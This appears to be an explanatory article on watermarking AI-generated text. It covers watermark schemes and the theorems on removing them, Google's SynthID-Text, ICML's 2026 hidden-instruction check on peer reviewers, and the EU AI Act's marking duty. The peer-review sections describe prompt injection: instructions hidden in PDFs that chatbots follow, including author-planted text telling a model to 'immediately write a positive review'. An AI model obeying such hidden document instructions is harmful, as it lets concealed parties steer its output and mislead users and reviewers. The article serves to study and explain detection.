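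AliMark therefore does not use the preceding sentence. Its key is a long secret string of 0s and 1s, and each sentence is meant to match the next few digits. The software reads a sentence's digits by checking on which side of several secret dividing planes its point lies. The model drafts several versions of each sentence and keeps one that matches, or comes as close as possible. The detector tries merging neighbouring sentences and splitting single ones, and looks for the version of the text that best fits the secret string. Deleting a sentence shifts the rest of the sequence but does not ruin it.

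In tests by Li, Qu and colleagues, AliMark beat earlier schemes under most kinds of rewriting, with the largest gains against the strongest rewriting models. However, it requires the model to write several drafts of every sentence. SemStamp's figures were measured at a false positive rate of 5%, which would be far too high for accusing anyone.

*Catch-22*, a theoretical analysis presented at a machine-learning conference in 2026, describes this difference in general terms. The usable evidence from a token-level watermark shrinks quadratically as people edit more of the text, while the evidence from a sentence-level watermark depends on how often a rewrite moves a sentence's meaning across one of the boundaries. A sentence-level watermark should therefore survive careful rewording better, but it offers no protection against someone who uses the AI text as notes and makes different points.

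### What the impossibility theorems rule out

Better schemes may raise the detection rate, but two theorems limit what they can achieve. Zhang, Edelman and colleagues (2023), in *Watermarks in the Sand*, distinguish strong watermarks from weak ones. A strong watermark is one that no attacker with realistic computing power can remove without clearly lowering the quality of the text. A weak one only has to survive certain specified changes, including at least copying and pasting. Their theorem rules out strong watermarks, assuming that an attacker can judge the quality of a text and generate variations of it. The variations must preserve quality often enough, and a long series of them must be able to lead from any good answer to any other.

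The argument depends on the detector having a low false positive rate. If the detector rarely flags text written without the key, only a small share of the good answers to a prompt can count as marked. An attacker who keeps changing the text, and rejects every change that makes it worse, will eventually reach an answer unrelated to the original, which the detector will flag no more often than it flags any unmarked text. The attacker needs neither the key nor a model as capable as the one that wrote the original.

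The theorem requires the final text to be as good as the original, but not to mean the same thing. An essay that makes different points qualifies if it would get the same grade. That suits a cheating student, but someone who needs to keep a particular argument or set of facts has fewer acceptable texts to choose from. If a question has only one correct answer, the attack fails, but no watermark is possible either.

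Zhang and colleagues also tried the attack on three watermarks. For the green-list scheme, the average z-score fell from 6.2 to 1.6. In GPT-4's comparisons of the texts before and after the attack, the originals scored only slightly better, by an average of 0.09 on a scale from −1 to 1. That score covers only the texts from which the attack had removed the watermark, so it does not measure how often an attacker would have to give up or accept worse writing.

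Harel-Canada, Erol and colleagues (2025) tested both assumptions in *Sandcastles in the Storm*. They altered watermarked texts up to 1,000 times, changing anything from a single word to the whole document at each step. In all 4,555 trials, a language model could still identify which of two starting texts the altered version came from. The best automatic judge of quality scored only 77% against human verdicts. The attacks removed the watermark in 26% of cases, or about 10% when counting only texts that people judged to be as good as the original.

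Harel-Canada and colleagues required much more of a successful attack than Aremu and colleagues, whose detector missed more than 80% of rewritten texts, so the two results only appear to conflict. Harel-Canada and colleagues compared the scores with those of unmarked text and had people judge the quality, while Aremu and colleagues only checked whether the detector still flagged the text at a strict threshold. A score can fall below such a threshold and still be well above that of ordinary unmarked text.

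The result of the 4,555 trials is also weaker evidence for watermarks than it seems, because a text can keep the topic and structure of its original, and so be easy to trace, after every statistical sign of the key is gone. Harel-Canada and colleagues showed that the random changes do not meet the proof's assumptions, but the proof gives one sufficient way to remove a watermark, and an attacker may succeed by another. The models that made and judged the changes mostly date from 2024 or before, and Zhang and colleagues had predicted that these assumptions would become easier to meet as models improve.

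The second theorem, from Falahati and Golab's *Fragile by Design* (2025), is about rewriting that does keep the meaning. They treat watermarking as a game between the company that adds the mark and a person who rewords the text, and prove that under idealised conditions no watermark can be both robust and imperceptible. The intuition is that a perfect rewriter would keep only the meaning and choose all the wording afresh, removing any signal in the wording. A signal could then survive only in the meaning, where it would change what readers learn from the text.

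Real rewriters are imperfect, so detection depends on how much of the signal survives and how long the text is. Falahati and Golab argue that robustness is fragile even against imperfect rewriters, and that removing a mark is often easier than adding one that lasts. They propose measuring how much robustness a company gains relative to the distortion in meaning. Those measurements have to come from tests like the ones above, not from the theorem, and the results will change with every new rewriting model.

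### How Google marks text in Gemini

Google has used its SynthID-Text watermark in the Gemini app and website since May 2024. Google believes this was the first large-scale deployment of a text watermark, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind open sources its AI text watermarking tool* (2024). *How Good is Post-Hoc Watermarking With Language Model Rephrasing?* (Fernandez, Sander and colleagues, 2025) traces watermarks for machine-generated text back to a 2011 method that Google Translate presumably used to keep its own translations out of its training data.

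Google DeepMind published the details of SynthID-Text in *Nature* in October 2024. The method picks each token by a knockout tournament:

1. The software draws a number of candidate tokens at random according to the model's probabilities. A likely word may come up several times.
2. From the key and the preceding tokens, it computes a 0 or a 1 for every token in the vocabulary, with a separate set of values for each round.
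3. It pairs off the candidates. In each pair, a candidate with a 1 beats a candidate with a 0, and a coin toss settles ties.
4. The winners meet in the next round, which uses the next set of values. The model writes the token that wins the last round.

Suppose the four candidates after "The weather today was cold and" are "grey", "overcast", "windy" and "grey" again. In the first round the key gives "overcast" and "windy" a 1 and "grey" a 0, so the first two advance. In the second round "overcast" has a 1 and "windy" a 0, so the model writes "overcast". The detector later recomputes each token's values for every round and averages them. The average is about one half in unmarked text but higher in marked text, because tokens with many 1s tend to win.

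How much higher the average is depends on how widely the model's probabilities were spread across tokens. If two candidates are different tokens, the winner has a 1 three times out of four, since it has a 0 only when both do. If they are the same token, it has a 1 half the time. The first round therefore raises the average by (1 − C)/4, where C is the chance that two random draws give the same token. When "overcast" and "grey" each have a probability of 50%, the increase is 0.125. When "Berlin" has a probability of 99.9%, it is about 0.0005.

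Averaged over all possible keys, either candidate in a pair is equally likely to win, so the winner is an ordinary draw from the model's probabilities and this version does not distort them. With 30 rounds, one of the settings that Fernandez and colleagues tested, a literal tournament would need more than a billion candidates. The software gets the same result by adjusting the probabilities once per round. If the tokens with a 1 have a total probability G, it multiplies each of their probabilities by 2 − G and every other token's probability by 1 − G.

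SynthID-Text also has a mode that makes the text slightly worse in return for a clearer watermark. Google tested whether the undistorted mode harms quality by evaluating about 20 million responses from live Gemini chats. It found no loss, according to Nature Asia's summary of the paper, and the watermark required negligible extra computation. This is strong evidence that a watermark need not make a chatbot noticeably worse on average in ordinary use, but the test didn't measure how well the watermark survives rewriting.

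Google made modest claims for its watermark from the start. Google DeepMind wrote in *Watermarking AI-generated text and video with SynthID* (2024) that the watermark withstands cropping, a few changed words and mild rewording, but that thorough rewriting or translation can greatly reduce the detector's confidence. The watermark works best on long, varied responses and less well on answers to factual questions. Google also acknowledged that it had not built the system to directly stop motivated adversaries such as hackers.

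Outside researchers Omidi, Dong and Wang reported in 2026, in *Google's LLM Watermarking System is Vulnerable to Layer Inflation Attack*, that they could completely defeat SynthID-Text without access to its inner workings. Forgery is also a risk for watermarks in general. In *No free lunch in LLM watermarking*, Pang (2024) found that 94% of texts marked with a green-list scheme still passed as marked after small changes had made them false.

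SynthID-Text's tournament method is not clearly better than older methods either. Fernandez and colleagues at Meta had models reword existing texts while adding various watermarks. With ordinary random sampling, Aaronson's 2022 scheme gave the best balance between quality and detectability, ahead of SynthID-Text and several other newer methods. The ranking may not hold when a chatbot answers a prompt instead of rewording a finished text.

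Google open-sourced the code for SynthID-Text in October 2024. Other developers can use it to watermark their own models' text and detect those watermarks with their own keys. The code alone is not enough to identify text from Gemini, because that requires Google's key. In May 2025, Google announced SynthID Detector, a web portal that checks uploaded text, images, audio and video for Google's watermarks. It opened first to a group of early testers, with a waiting list for journalists and researchers.

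### Searching a provider's logs

The alternative mentioned earlier, searching a log of everything a provider's models have written, can still work after a rewrite has broken up the original token sequences because it looks for similar content. For example, a reworded essay on the causes of the First World War will still share most of its names, dates and points with the logged version.

Kirchenbauer and colleagues compared watermarking with log search on texts of 1,000 tokens. Log search matched or outperformed the watermark on text that a model had reworded, but the watermark did better when someone had pasted AI passages into a longer human document. Adding more human writing around a passage makes the document as a whole less similar to anything in the log, while a watermark detector can still search for a stretch of text with an unusually high score.

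The provider would have to measure the false positive rate of a log search, as with a style detector. Thousands of students may ask the same chatbot about the same set book, and an essay that a student wrote without help may resemble one of the answers. The false positive rate could rise as the log grows. The log also omits text from models that people run on their own computers.

The bigger problem is privacy. The provider has to keep a copy of every response, including answers about people's illnesses and drafts of their private letters, for as long as anyone might want to check it. Thieves or courts could then obtain material that the company would otherwise have deleted. If customers can opt out of storage, the people with the most to hide will presumably do so.

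Even a search that returns only "match" or "no match" can reveal private information. A manager who suspects that an employee is preparing a complaint could guess what it says, submit that text, and learn whether somebody had asked a chatbot for a similar letter. The provider could limit who may search, or store condensed fingerprints instead of the full text. But a fingerprint that still matches after rewriting has to preserve some information about the content. A company can run a watermark detector without keeping anybody's conversations.

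## Hidden marks in peer review

Google adds its own watermark and holds the key. With in-context watermarking, someone can mark a chatbot's answers without the AI company's help, by hiding an instruction in a document that users may give the chatbot. Liu and colleagues argue that the technique suits trusted parties such as conference organisers and teachers. These parties gain a way to detect misuse, other users' answers are no worse, and the AI company only has to let its model follow the instruction.

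In 2026 the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) used the technique to check its peer reviewers, the researchers who judge submitted papers. A reviewer can upload a paper to a chatbot and submit the answer as a review. If the organisers have hidden an instruction in the PDF, that review will probably contain phrases they chose. The mark is a few words long and does not run through the whole text, so anyone who suspects it can remove it with almost no effort.

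### Phrases drawn at random

In *Detecting LLM-Generated Peer Reviews*, Rao, Kumar and colleagues (2025) drew each paper's phrase at random from a long list. A person who writes a review unaided doesn't know which phrase was drawn and can match it only by luck, so the organiser can calculate the odds of a match whatever the person's style. Searching reviews for expressions that chatbots overuse would be simpler, but it would accuse the same people every time, because some people naturally write that way.

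The researchers tried three kinds of phrase: an invented citation, made from one of 9,999 surnames and one of 11 years; a set opening for the review, with 1,200 possible wordings; and a rare technical term from a list of 1,000. They hid the instructions in papers from an earlier conference, ICLR 2024, had models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic write reviews, and then had a model reword the marked reviews. In a separate test, they mixed 100 marked reviews into 28,028 unmarked ones and allowed at most a 1% chance of accusing even one unmarked review.

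| Phrase | Possible versions | AI reviews that contained it | Survived rewording | Found among 28,028 unmarked reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented citation | 109,989 | 95–100% | 94–100% | 100% |
| Set opening | 1,200 | 80–96% | 0% | 4% |
| Technical term | 1,000 | 45–95% | 81–95% | 0% |

The ranges cover the different models when the instruction was hidden in the simplest way. The citation survived rewording far better than the statistical watermarks in the previous section, because a rewriting model tends to keep names and dates unchanged. But a person who checks the references may notice that the cited work doesn't exist.

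### Limiting false accusations across thousands of reviews

The last column of the table differs so much because of the number of versions. Suppose an unmarked review happens to contain k of the N phrases on the list. The organisers drew one phrase at random, so the chance that they drew one of those k is k/N. Across a whole conference, the chance of even one false accusation is at most the sum of these chances,

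(k₁ + k₂ + k₃ + …) / N.

The ICLR reviews contained an average of 0.025 listed citations each, or about 700 in total. Dividing by the 109,989 citations on the list gives a 0.6% chance of a false accusation. This is within the 1% limit, so the organisers could safely accuse every reviewer whose review contained the citation drawn for that paper. Technical terms were much more common, at 4.7 per review, or about 133,000 in total. Because that list had only 1,000 terms, searching each review for the term drawn for its paper would produce about 130 false accusations.

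When the total is too high, Rao and colleagues' test drops the most common phrases, and the reviews that contain the most of them, until the total is within the limit. It does this before anyone looks at which phrases the organisers drew, because otherwise the odds would no longer be valid. For the technical terms, the test had to drop so much that it found none of the 100 marked reviews.

A standard statistical correction would have divided the permitted 1% risk equally among the reviews, allowing each a risk of about one in 2.8 million. A single matching citation carries a higher risk, one in 109,989, so the organisers could never have flagged anybody. Adding up the matches works better because most reviews contain no listed citation and use none of the permitted risk.

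### The ICML check

In 2026, ICML had two policies on reviewers' use of language models. Policy A banned them at every stage of reviewing, except for inadvertent use through tools such as web search and spelling checkers. Policy B let reviewers use them to understand a paper and polish a review, but not to judge the paper or write the review. Everyone under Policy A had either chosen it or said that both policies were acceptable, according to the organisers' own account, *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik et al., 2026).

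ICML required most submissions to nominate one of their authors as a reviewer. Its *Peer-review Ethics* page listed breaking the AI policy as a neglect of duty, for which reviewers could lose all the papers they had submitted.

The organisers built a dictionary of 170,000 phrases and drew two for each paper. In trials shortly before the submission deadline, most models followed the hidden instruction more than 80% of the time. The check flagged 795 reviews by 506 Policy A reviewers, about 1% of the conference's reviews. A person then looked at every flagged review, partly to make sure the reviewer hadn't just been pointing out the hidden text.

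ICML deleted the flagged reviews. It also rejected 497 papers, about 2% of all submissions, because the reviewers nominated for them had broken the rule. The rejections affected co-authors, who may have known nothing about the reviews. These papers had 398 nominated reviewers among those who broke the rule, and the other 108 had no current submission tied to their reviewing. ICML removed 51 people from the reviewer pool because the check had flagged more than half of their reviews.

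Agarwal and colleagues put the chance of even one accidental match among all Policy A reviews at one in 10,000. The chance is this low because a match required two phrases. Suppose an ordinary review contains eight phrases from the dictionary by chance. With one phrase per paper, the organisers could expect two or three false flags across the roughly 53,000 Policy A reviews. With two phrases, they could expect about 0.0001. A style detector with a false positive rate of 0.1%, which would be very good, could wrongly flag about 50 reviews.

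That calculation covers only coincidence, but some reviewers also wrote to the organisers and admitted what they had done. The organisers claimed only that the reviewer behind a flagged review had used a language model at some point, which was enough to violate Policy A. They did not claim to know how much of the review the reviewer had written, or whether it was any good.

### How much the check missed

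A later study of the same conference suggests that far more reviewers broke the rule than the check caught. For *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review*, Kim, Deng and colleagues (2026) surveyed reviewers anonymously in July, excluding those the check had caught. Of the Policy A reviewers who replied, 22.5% said they had used a language model. About 11,000 people reviewed under Policy A, so if the replies are typical, some 2,400 broke the rule without being caught, and the check caught roughly one rule-breaker in six. The share caught could well be lower, since people tend to under-report breaking rules even in anonymous surveys.

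Few of those 2,400 needed to evade detection, because the hidden phrases reach a review only if the reviewer gives the PDF to a chatbot and then uses its output. Across both policies, the most common uses of a model were polishing the reviewer's own text and explaining the paper. The mark detects little of this use. About 91.5% of the Policy B reviewers in the survey reported using a model, but the same test flagged only about 2.9% of their reviews. ICML took no action over the flagged reviews.

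Kim and colleagues also ran a sample of reviews through Pangram, the style detector, which classified only 52% of the reviews of Policy A papers as human-written. Pangram can mistake polished human writing for AI text, so a chatbot didn't necessarily write the other 48%.

The ban changed behaviour. ICML randomly assigned a policy to some of the reviewers who would accept either, and Pangram classified 48% of the reviews under Policy A and 35% under Policy B as human-written. But the organisers hid instructions in the papers both groups reviewed, so the difference measures the effect of the rule, not whether the mark deterred anyone.

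It is less clear that the ban improved the conference's decisions. Among papers whose authors were willing to have either policy, ICML accepted 27.0% of those it randomly moved to Policy A and 26.5% of the rest. The two groups' scores were also nearly identical. The better reason to enforce the ban is that ICML had promised it to authors, who insisted on Policy A for 29% of the main-track papers.

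### Why 506 reviewers took no precautions

In the earlier model, a user removes a mark when c < p · d · L. ICML checked every Policy A review, so p, the chance of being checked, was 1. For someone who pasted in a whole AI review, d, the chance that a check would detect the mark, was probably around 0.8. L, the loss from being caught, included a paper for most of those caught. The effort of removing the mark, c, was a few minutes' work. Under the model, all 506 reviewers who were caught should have removed the mark, but none did.

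The reviewers who were caught could have found out about the method. Agarwal and colleagues admit that it is easy to get around, especially once it is public, and that it was public for almost the entire review period. Only the particular phrases were secret. The reviewers were also machine-learning researchers, who are better placed than most to guess how such a trap works. In the model, users know how likely a check is, but these reviewers presumably either never thought about it or assumed that nobody would look.

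This is much stronger evidence than anecdotes about students that many rule-breakers are careless. It doesn't show what proportion are careless, because nobody can count the reviewers who found the phrases and deleted them.

ICML also had advantages over a company that watermarks its model's text. It wrote the rule, knew who had agreed to it, received every review and could punish the people responsible. Because Policy A banned all AI use, a match proved a violation. A university that finds Claude's watermark in an essay still has to decide whether the student used Claude in a way its rules forbid. ICML also used each pair of phrases for only one paper in one year. A company's watermark is in every long answer, month after month, so users have time to learn about it and look for a way around it.

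A teacher who sets homework is closer to ICML's position. *On Seeding Watermarks to Detect Verbatim LLM Copy-Paste Responses* (2026) adapts the method to take-home assignments, assuming that most students who cheat paste the question into a chatbot unchanged.

Unlike a mark that depends on hidden text in the PDF, a company's watermark would be present even if a chatbot wrote the review only from the reviewer's notes. Deleting one odd phrase would not remove it.

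### Once reviewers know

Later in 2026, NeurIPS, another large machine-learning conference, hid instructions in its papers. Nihar Shah, ICML's scientific integrity chair and one of the method's inventors, had shared the details. Reviewers soon noticed the instructions, according to The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conference's use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews*. Sara Atito of the University of Surrey found the same instruction in all four papers she was reviewing and in the conference's copy of her own.

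The phrases included "The claims of the paper", which a person could easily write. If NeurIPS used the same phrases in every paper, the guarantee that Rao and colleagues proved would not apply, because it depends on a fresh random draw. NeurIPS declined to discuss the details, saying doing so would make the method less effective. Secrecy may be necessary during reviewing, but an accused reviewer needs to know how the organisers chose the phrases.

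Honest reviewers can also misread what they find. Sören Auer of Leibniz University Hannover at first rejected a paper because he thought its authors had planted the instruction. His suspicion was reasonable, because some authors do hide text that tells a chatbot to praise their work. In November 2026 the publisher Taylor & Francis retracted a study containing the words "immediately write a positive review", according to Times Higher Education's *AI prompt paper retracted by publisher after investigation* (2026). Auer withdrew his objection after finding hidden text in a second paper. NeurIPS has told reviewers who ask about hidden text not to penalise the authors, but that doesn't help if a reviewer never asks.

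Auer also objects to the method itself, because he thinks a trap that presumes bad faith damages the trust reviewing depends on. Shah told The Transmitter that ICML's check had received "overwhelming support" from researchers tired of pasted reviews. Both may be right, since the check benefits authors by putting reviewers under suspicion, though many people at these conferences are authors and reviewers at once.

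The method will probably catch fewer people each year. Some researchers surveyed by Kim and colleagues praised it but called it "already obsolete" because reviewers and newer models could get around it. ICML's experience suggests that the method can still catch some people after it becomes public knowledge, but news that a conference rejected 497 papers reaches more people than a technical warning does.

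Changes in the models may matter more. The method works only because a chatbot follows instructions it finds in a document. The same security weakness lets a malicious web page hijack an AI assistant, so AI companies have a strong reason to fix it. That undermines Liu and colleagues' hope that the companies can stay neutral and let their models follow such instructions.

*SemTrace* (2026) proposes a mark that would be harder to notice. At several points in the review, a hidden instruction tells the model which of two true facts from the paper to mention, and a detector then checks which facts appear. Nothing in the review looks odd, and rewording should leave the facts in place. But a person who mentions one fact from a pair has a 50% chance of picking the marked one. To match ICML's guarantee of at most a one in 10,000 chance of any false flag across 53,000 reviews, a flagged review would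 have to agree with the instruction on about 29 pairs, and a typical ICML review is only about 3,500 characters long. The mark would also still depend on the model following a hidden instruction.

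## The European duty on AI companies to mark text

Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act requires providers of AI systems that generate text, images, audio or video to put a machine-readable mark on the output and make sure that people can detect it as AI-generated or AI-altered. A company that marks its text but offers no way to detect the mark breaks the rule.

### Who must comply, and by when

The provider is the organisation that puts an AI system on the EU market, or into service there, under its own name. It can be based anywhere, and the duty applies even if the product is free. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), a public authority that builds a chatbot for its own use is also a provider, as is a firm that retrains another company's system and puts the result into service under its own brand.

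The duty took effect on 2 August 2026, but an amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI, gave companies with systems already on the market until 2 December. The EU published that regulation on 24 July, nine days before the original deadline, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). The extension has now ended, as Jarovsky noted in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (2026). Companies don't have to mark text their systems generated before 2 August.

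The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, it is the lower of the two. A company with a turnover of €10 billion could pay up to €300 million, and a start-up with a turnover of €2 million could pay up to €60,000.

The AI Office, which is part of the Commission, supervises chatbots built on their provider's own model, such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. The Council of the EU's (2026) text of the amending regulation extends this to chatbots whose model comes from another company in the same group. National authorities supervise most other systems. Anyone with grounds to suspect a breach can file a complaint.

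### Four qualities and a qualifier

Article 50(2) requires marking and detection to be "effective, interoperable, robust and reliable as far as this is technically feasible". The Commission's guidelines define the four qualities roughly as follows:

- **Effective:** the provider's system detects its own marks, and people can use the result to tell its output from other content.
- **Reliable:** detection is accurate under normal conditions, across all the kinds of content the system produces.
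- **Robust:** detection stays accurate after common alterations and deliberate attacks.
- **Interoperable:** detection works across different companies' systems, whatever marking technique each one uses.

The four requirements apply only as far as is technically feasible. According to the Commission, a method is technically feasible if a provider could implement it with technology available now, so providers don't have to use methods that don't exist yet or aren't on the market. Feasibility doesn't depend on a company's resources, so a small provider isn't excused because it has no watermarking experts, although the Act also allows for the cost of each method.

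Providers must also keep up with the "state of the art", but the Commission takes this to mean accepted good practice, which may lag behind the latest research. A company would not have to adopt a sentence-level watermark like AliMark because one paper reports good results, but it would have to reconsider once such methods became established.

### What companies need not mark

The Commission says the duty is meant to help people tell AI content from other content and so reduce deception. It therefore does not cover text that no person is meant to read or act on, such as messages between AI agents or the intermediate reasoning a model produces before it answers. Source code is also exempt because it is written for a computer to run, and the exemption can extend to comments in ordinary language that are integral to the code. Much of what coding assistants write is therefore exempt. So are single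 words, image captions and interface labels.

Internal business text is also exempt from the marking duty, but only if it is strictly technical, meant only for a limited group of professionals, and not intended to leave the company.

The Act exempts AI systems to the extent that they assist with standard editing or don't substantially alter the user's input. The Commission counts spelling and grammar corrections, minor stylistic polishing, transcription and translation as exempt, but not summaries, which must be marked. A chatbot that does both kinds of work has to mark only the output that isn't exempt, though its provider may find it simpler to mark everything.

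The exemption for translation makes sense when a person wrote the original, since the ideas and arguments are still the author's. But it also covers the translation of an article that a chatbot wrote. Translation would mostly destroy the article's watermark, and the company that supplied the translation tool need not add a new one. The EU has 24 official languages, so a lot of AI text could lose its mark this way without anyone breaking the rules or trying to hide anything. Anthropic's watermark goes further than the guidelines require, because it also marks Claude's translations.

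The guidelines are less clear about paraphrasing. In one of their examples, a rewrite needs a mark if it changes "style, structure and meaning". But under their general definition, a material change to "meaning, style or intent" counts as more than standard editing. A good paraphrase changes the style and keeps the meaning, so the provider has to mark it under the definition but perhaps not under the example.

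Whether a company must mark text that its chatbot paraphrases matters a great deal for the dispute about removal. Suppose someone has a second company's chatbot reword an essay that Claude wrote. If the second company has to mark the result, its mark replaces the first company's, and a detector can still identify the essay as AI text. This is probably the best argument for imposing the duty on every provider at once. If the second company does not have to mark a paraphrase, the essay can end up unmarked even though both companies followed the rules. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

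### What the Code requires for plain text

The voluntary *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues) specifies the marking techniques that Article 50(2) leaves open. Independent academics led the drafting, and the European Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have confirmed that following the code is an adequate way to comply. The final text requires most content to carry at least two layers of marking: signed metadata and a watermark. Plain text needs only a watermark because it cannot carry metadata.

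Text in a Word file or a PDF still needs both layers. The boundary between containers and plain text is a little odd, because the Code treats an HTML file as a container that can hold metadata but the words shown on a website as plain text.

Signatories need not watermark text shorter than 200 tokens, about 150 words of English. That excludes many emails, product reviews and social media posts. The cut-off in words will vary because companies divide text into tokens differently, and text in many European languages takes more tokens per word than English does. The drafters chose 200 because they thought current methods could reach "at least a basic level of reliability" at that length, and they expect the threshold to fall. In Nemecek and colleagues' tests of SynthID-Text, however, the detector missed most unedited passages of that length.

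This threshold is separate from the guidelines' exemption for captions and single words. The Act covers a 100-word restaurant review written by a chatbot, because people will read it and may act on it. But the Code excuses signatories from watermarking the review, because a detector could not reliably find the mark.

**Detectors.** If the public may see a system's output, the public must normally have free access to the detector. For plain text, signatories may restrict access to verified experts, because the results are less reliable and could mislead people. The experts include regulators, journalists, fact-checkers, researchers and educational organisations. A university could check an essay, but a student it accuses might not be able to run the same check. The university can download a signed record of the result, which would at least let the student confirm which text the detector examined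 and when.

The restriction is meant to last only until better detectors become standard. It is hard to reconcile with the Commission's own guidelines, which require detection to be available to anyone who may be exposed to the content.

A provider may keep a searchable log of what its models write, but the Code does not accept this as a substitute for a watermark. The log may record only the output, and the provider must let users control what it stores and for how long. A user who wants to avoid detection can therefore keep their text out of the log.

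**Removal tools.** Signatories promise not to offer, promote or advertise tools whose purpose is to circumvent the marks. The promise does not cover general chatbots that can reword text, because they have other purposes. It also does not bind the independent developers who released removal tools after Anthropic's announcement. Microsoft has signed the Code and owns GitHub, where one of those tools became popular, but the wording leaves unclear whether hosting other people's code counts as offering it. Signatories must also forbid users to tamper with metadata, but they need not forbid removing watermarks.

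A teacher who suspects that a chatbot wrote an essay usually doesn't know which one, so they don't know which detector to use. By 2 February 2027, signatories must make their detectors interoperable. They can adopt a standard way of sending a text to the relevant detectors, build a shared detector, add a public "signpost" to the content that indicates which detector to use, or choose another solution that works comparably well.

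Checking a text with more detectors raises the risk of a false alarm. If a teacher runs an essay written without AI through ten companies' detectors, each with a false positive rate of 1%, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 10%, if the errors are independent. A signpost to the right detector would avoid most of those checks. But in plain text the signpost would presumably have to be another pattern in the wording, which rewriting would also weaken.

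### Rewriting under Measure 3.3

Measure 3.3 of the Code covers robustness and separates typical processing from malicious behaviour. Signatories must ensure that their marking and detection are robust to typical processing, which for text includes replacing words, inserting or deleting characters, paraphrasing, "translation cycles" (into another language and back), and printing a page and scanning it again. Malicious behaviour includes copying a mark onto other content, altering it and removing it. The specific duty for these attacks is to assess how well the marks withstand them, and signatories choose which plausible real-world threats to consider.

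The rule on typical processing, taken literally, requires more than current text watermarks can do. Guo and colleagues found that detectors did little better than guessing on some watermarks after a translation cycle. But the whole measure applies only "to the extent technically feasible". Signatories are also asked to maintain "intended performance levels", which neither the Code nor the guidelines specify.

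The distinction between processing and attack suits images better than text. Compressing a photograph to email it is different from running software designed to strip out its watermark. With text, an innocent user and a cheat may do the same thing. One has a chatbot reword an essay because it reads stiffly, and the other does it to hide where the essay came from. The detector receives the same words in both cases, so a watermark survives both rewrites or neither. For plain text, the Code's requirement on paraphrasing therefore also covers deliberate removal, and companies can meet it only because of the feasibility clause.

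Another reason the test for malicious behaviour fits text badly is that a watermark removed by rewriting leaves no evidence of tampering. Signatories are supposed to measure whether their system can detect when someone has tampered with a mark to misrepresent where the content came from, which a digital signature can show. The test may be more useful against forged marks.

### How a removable mark can comply

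Suppose a provider tests its watermark on 400-token answers, with the detector set to wrongly flag no more than one in a thousand unmarked texts. The detector finds 95% of the unedited answers and 15% of those that another model has reworded. The provider records both figures and shows that no established method does better without making the text noticeably worse or costing far more. It then has a good case that it complies with Article 50(2), even though the detector misses most reworded answers.

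The duty is relative to what other methods can achieve, so the case would be much weaker if an established method would have found 40% of the reworded answers at a similar cost. This comparison can matter, because Aremu and colleagues found several times as many reworded answers mainly by changing the watermark's settings. However, their work is too recent to count as accepted good practice.

A fixed minimum would be easier to enforce, but it is hard to see where the drafters could have set it. Aremu and colleagues fell far short of detecting half of all reworded answers, so if the Code had required that rate, providers might have had no lawful way to offer a chatbot in the EU. A 10% minimum would have given providers little reason to do better.

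The Code therefore concedes much of the critics' technical case. It accepts that text watermarks are less reliable and less robust than other marks, and for that reason lets companies keep the detectors from the public, but it does not accept that the marks are useless. Defenders of partial provenance argue that finding some AI text is worth the effort, and if they are right, a duty to do what is feasible is reasonable. But neither the Code nor the guidelines estimate how much text people will leave unaltered, so they do not answer the critics on that point.

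The Commission says the transparency duties should reduce impersonation, fraud and manipulation at scale, but the people who do these things are the most likely to remove a mark. The rule is easier to defend as a way to identify AI text from people who have little reason to hide their use of AI, or who make little effort to hide it.

The lack of a number also matters for text that nobody rewrites, because a provider whose customers dislike watermarks has some reason to choose a faint one. Until the AI Office endorses common benchmarks, signatories test their marks using internal benchmarks and good industry practice. They may bring in independent experts but don't have to, and the Code does not require them to publish the results. The authorities can request a provider's documentation and access to its marking and detection systems, so they could notice a faint watermark, but outsiders mostly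 could not.

### What changed between the drafts

The *First Draft Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, 2025) proposed a watermark on all text, backed by several other measures. Its drafters asked for advice on very short texts and source code, which they described as difficult to mark. The *Second Draft Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, 2026), released in March 2026, made most of the other measures optional. The drafters said they had made elements voluntary where these went beyond what the Act requires. The news service Agence Europe reported the change under the headline *European Commission eases transparency obligations for AI model providers*.

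| Rule for text | December 2025 | March 2026 | Final, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watermark | All text | All but "very short" text, with no figure | All but text under 200 tokens |
| Signed certificate of origin for plain text | Mandatory | Encouraged | Absent |
| Logging | Mandatory where the marks fall short | Optional | Optional, and not enough alone |
| Detection without a mark, for instance by style | Mandatory for model providers, as an alternative to logging | Optional | Optional |
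| Access to the watermark detector | Users and other interested parties | Users, readers and other legitimate parties | Verified experts only, if the provider chooses |
| Robustness | "High level" | "High level", as far as feasible | "Intended performance levels", as far as feasible |
| Terms of use must forbid removal of | All marks | All marks | Metadata only |

The certificate would have let users download a signed copy of a chatbot's answer to prove where it came from. It would have helped people who want to be open about using AI, but anyone hiding their use of it would not have shown the certificate. Losing mandatory logging and style detection matters more for rewritten text, because both can work after the watermark is gone. But logging raises the privacy problems described earlier, and the final Code's drafters did not consider detection without a mark mature enough to meet the Act's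 requirements.

All three versions list paraphrasing among the changes a mark should survive. The final version adds word replacement and translation cycles to the list for text, but sets a looser standard. It also omits the second draft's attack success rate, which is the share of attempts to remove or falsify a mark that succeed.

That omission is less serious than it looks, at least for removal, because signatories still have to report error rates after attacks, which contain nearly the same information. In the example above, the detector found 95 of every 100 marked texts before rewriting and 15 after. If those 15 were all among the original 95, the attack succeeded on 80 of 95 texts, or 84%. Regulators still lack a threshold above which that rate would count as too high.

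Another change affects models that people can download. The first draft would have required signatories that release open-weight models to build a watermark into the weights during training. The drafters acknowledged that such a mark offers limited security, because the key has to come with the model in some form. Later versions only encourage model providers to add marks. Dropping the requirement gave up some detection, because casual users might well have left a built-in watermark alone, though probably very little among people determined to evade it.

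### Who signed

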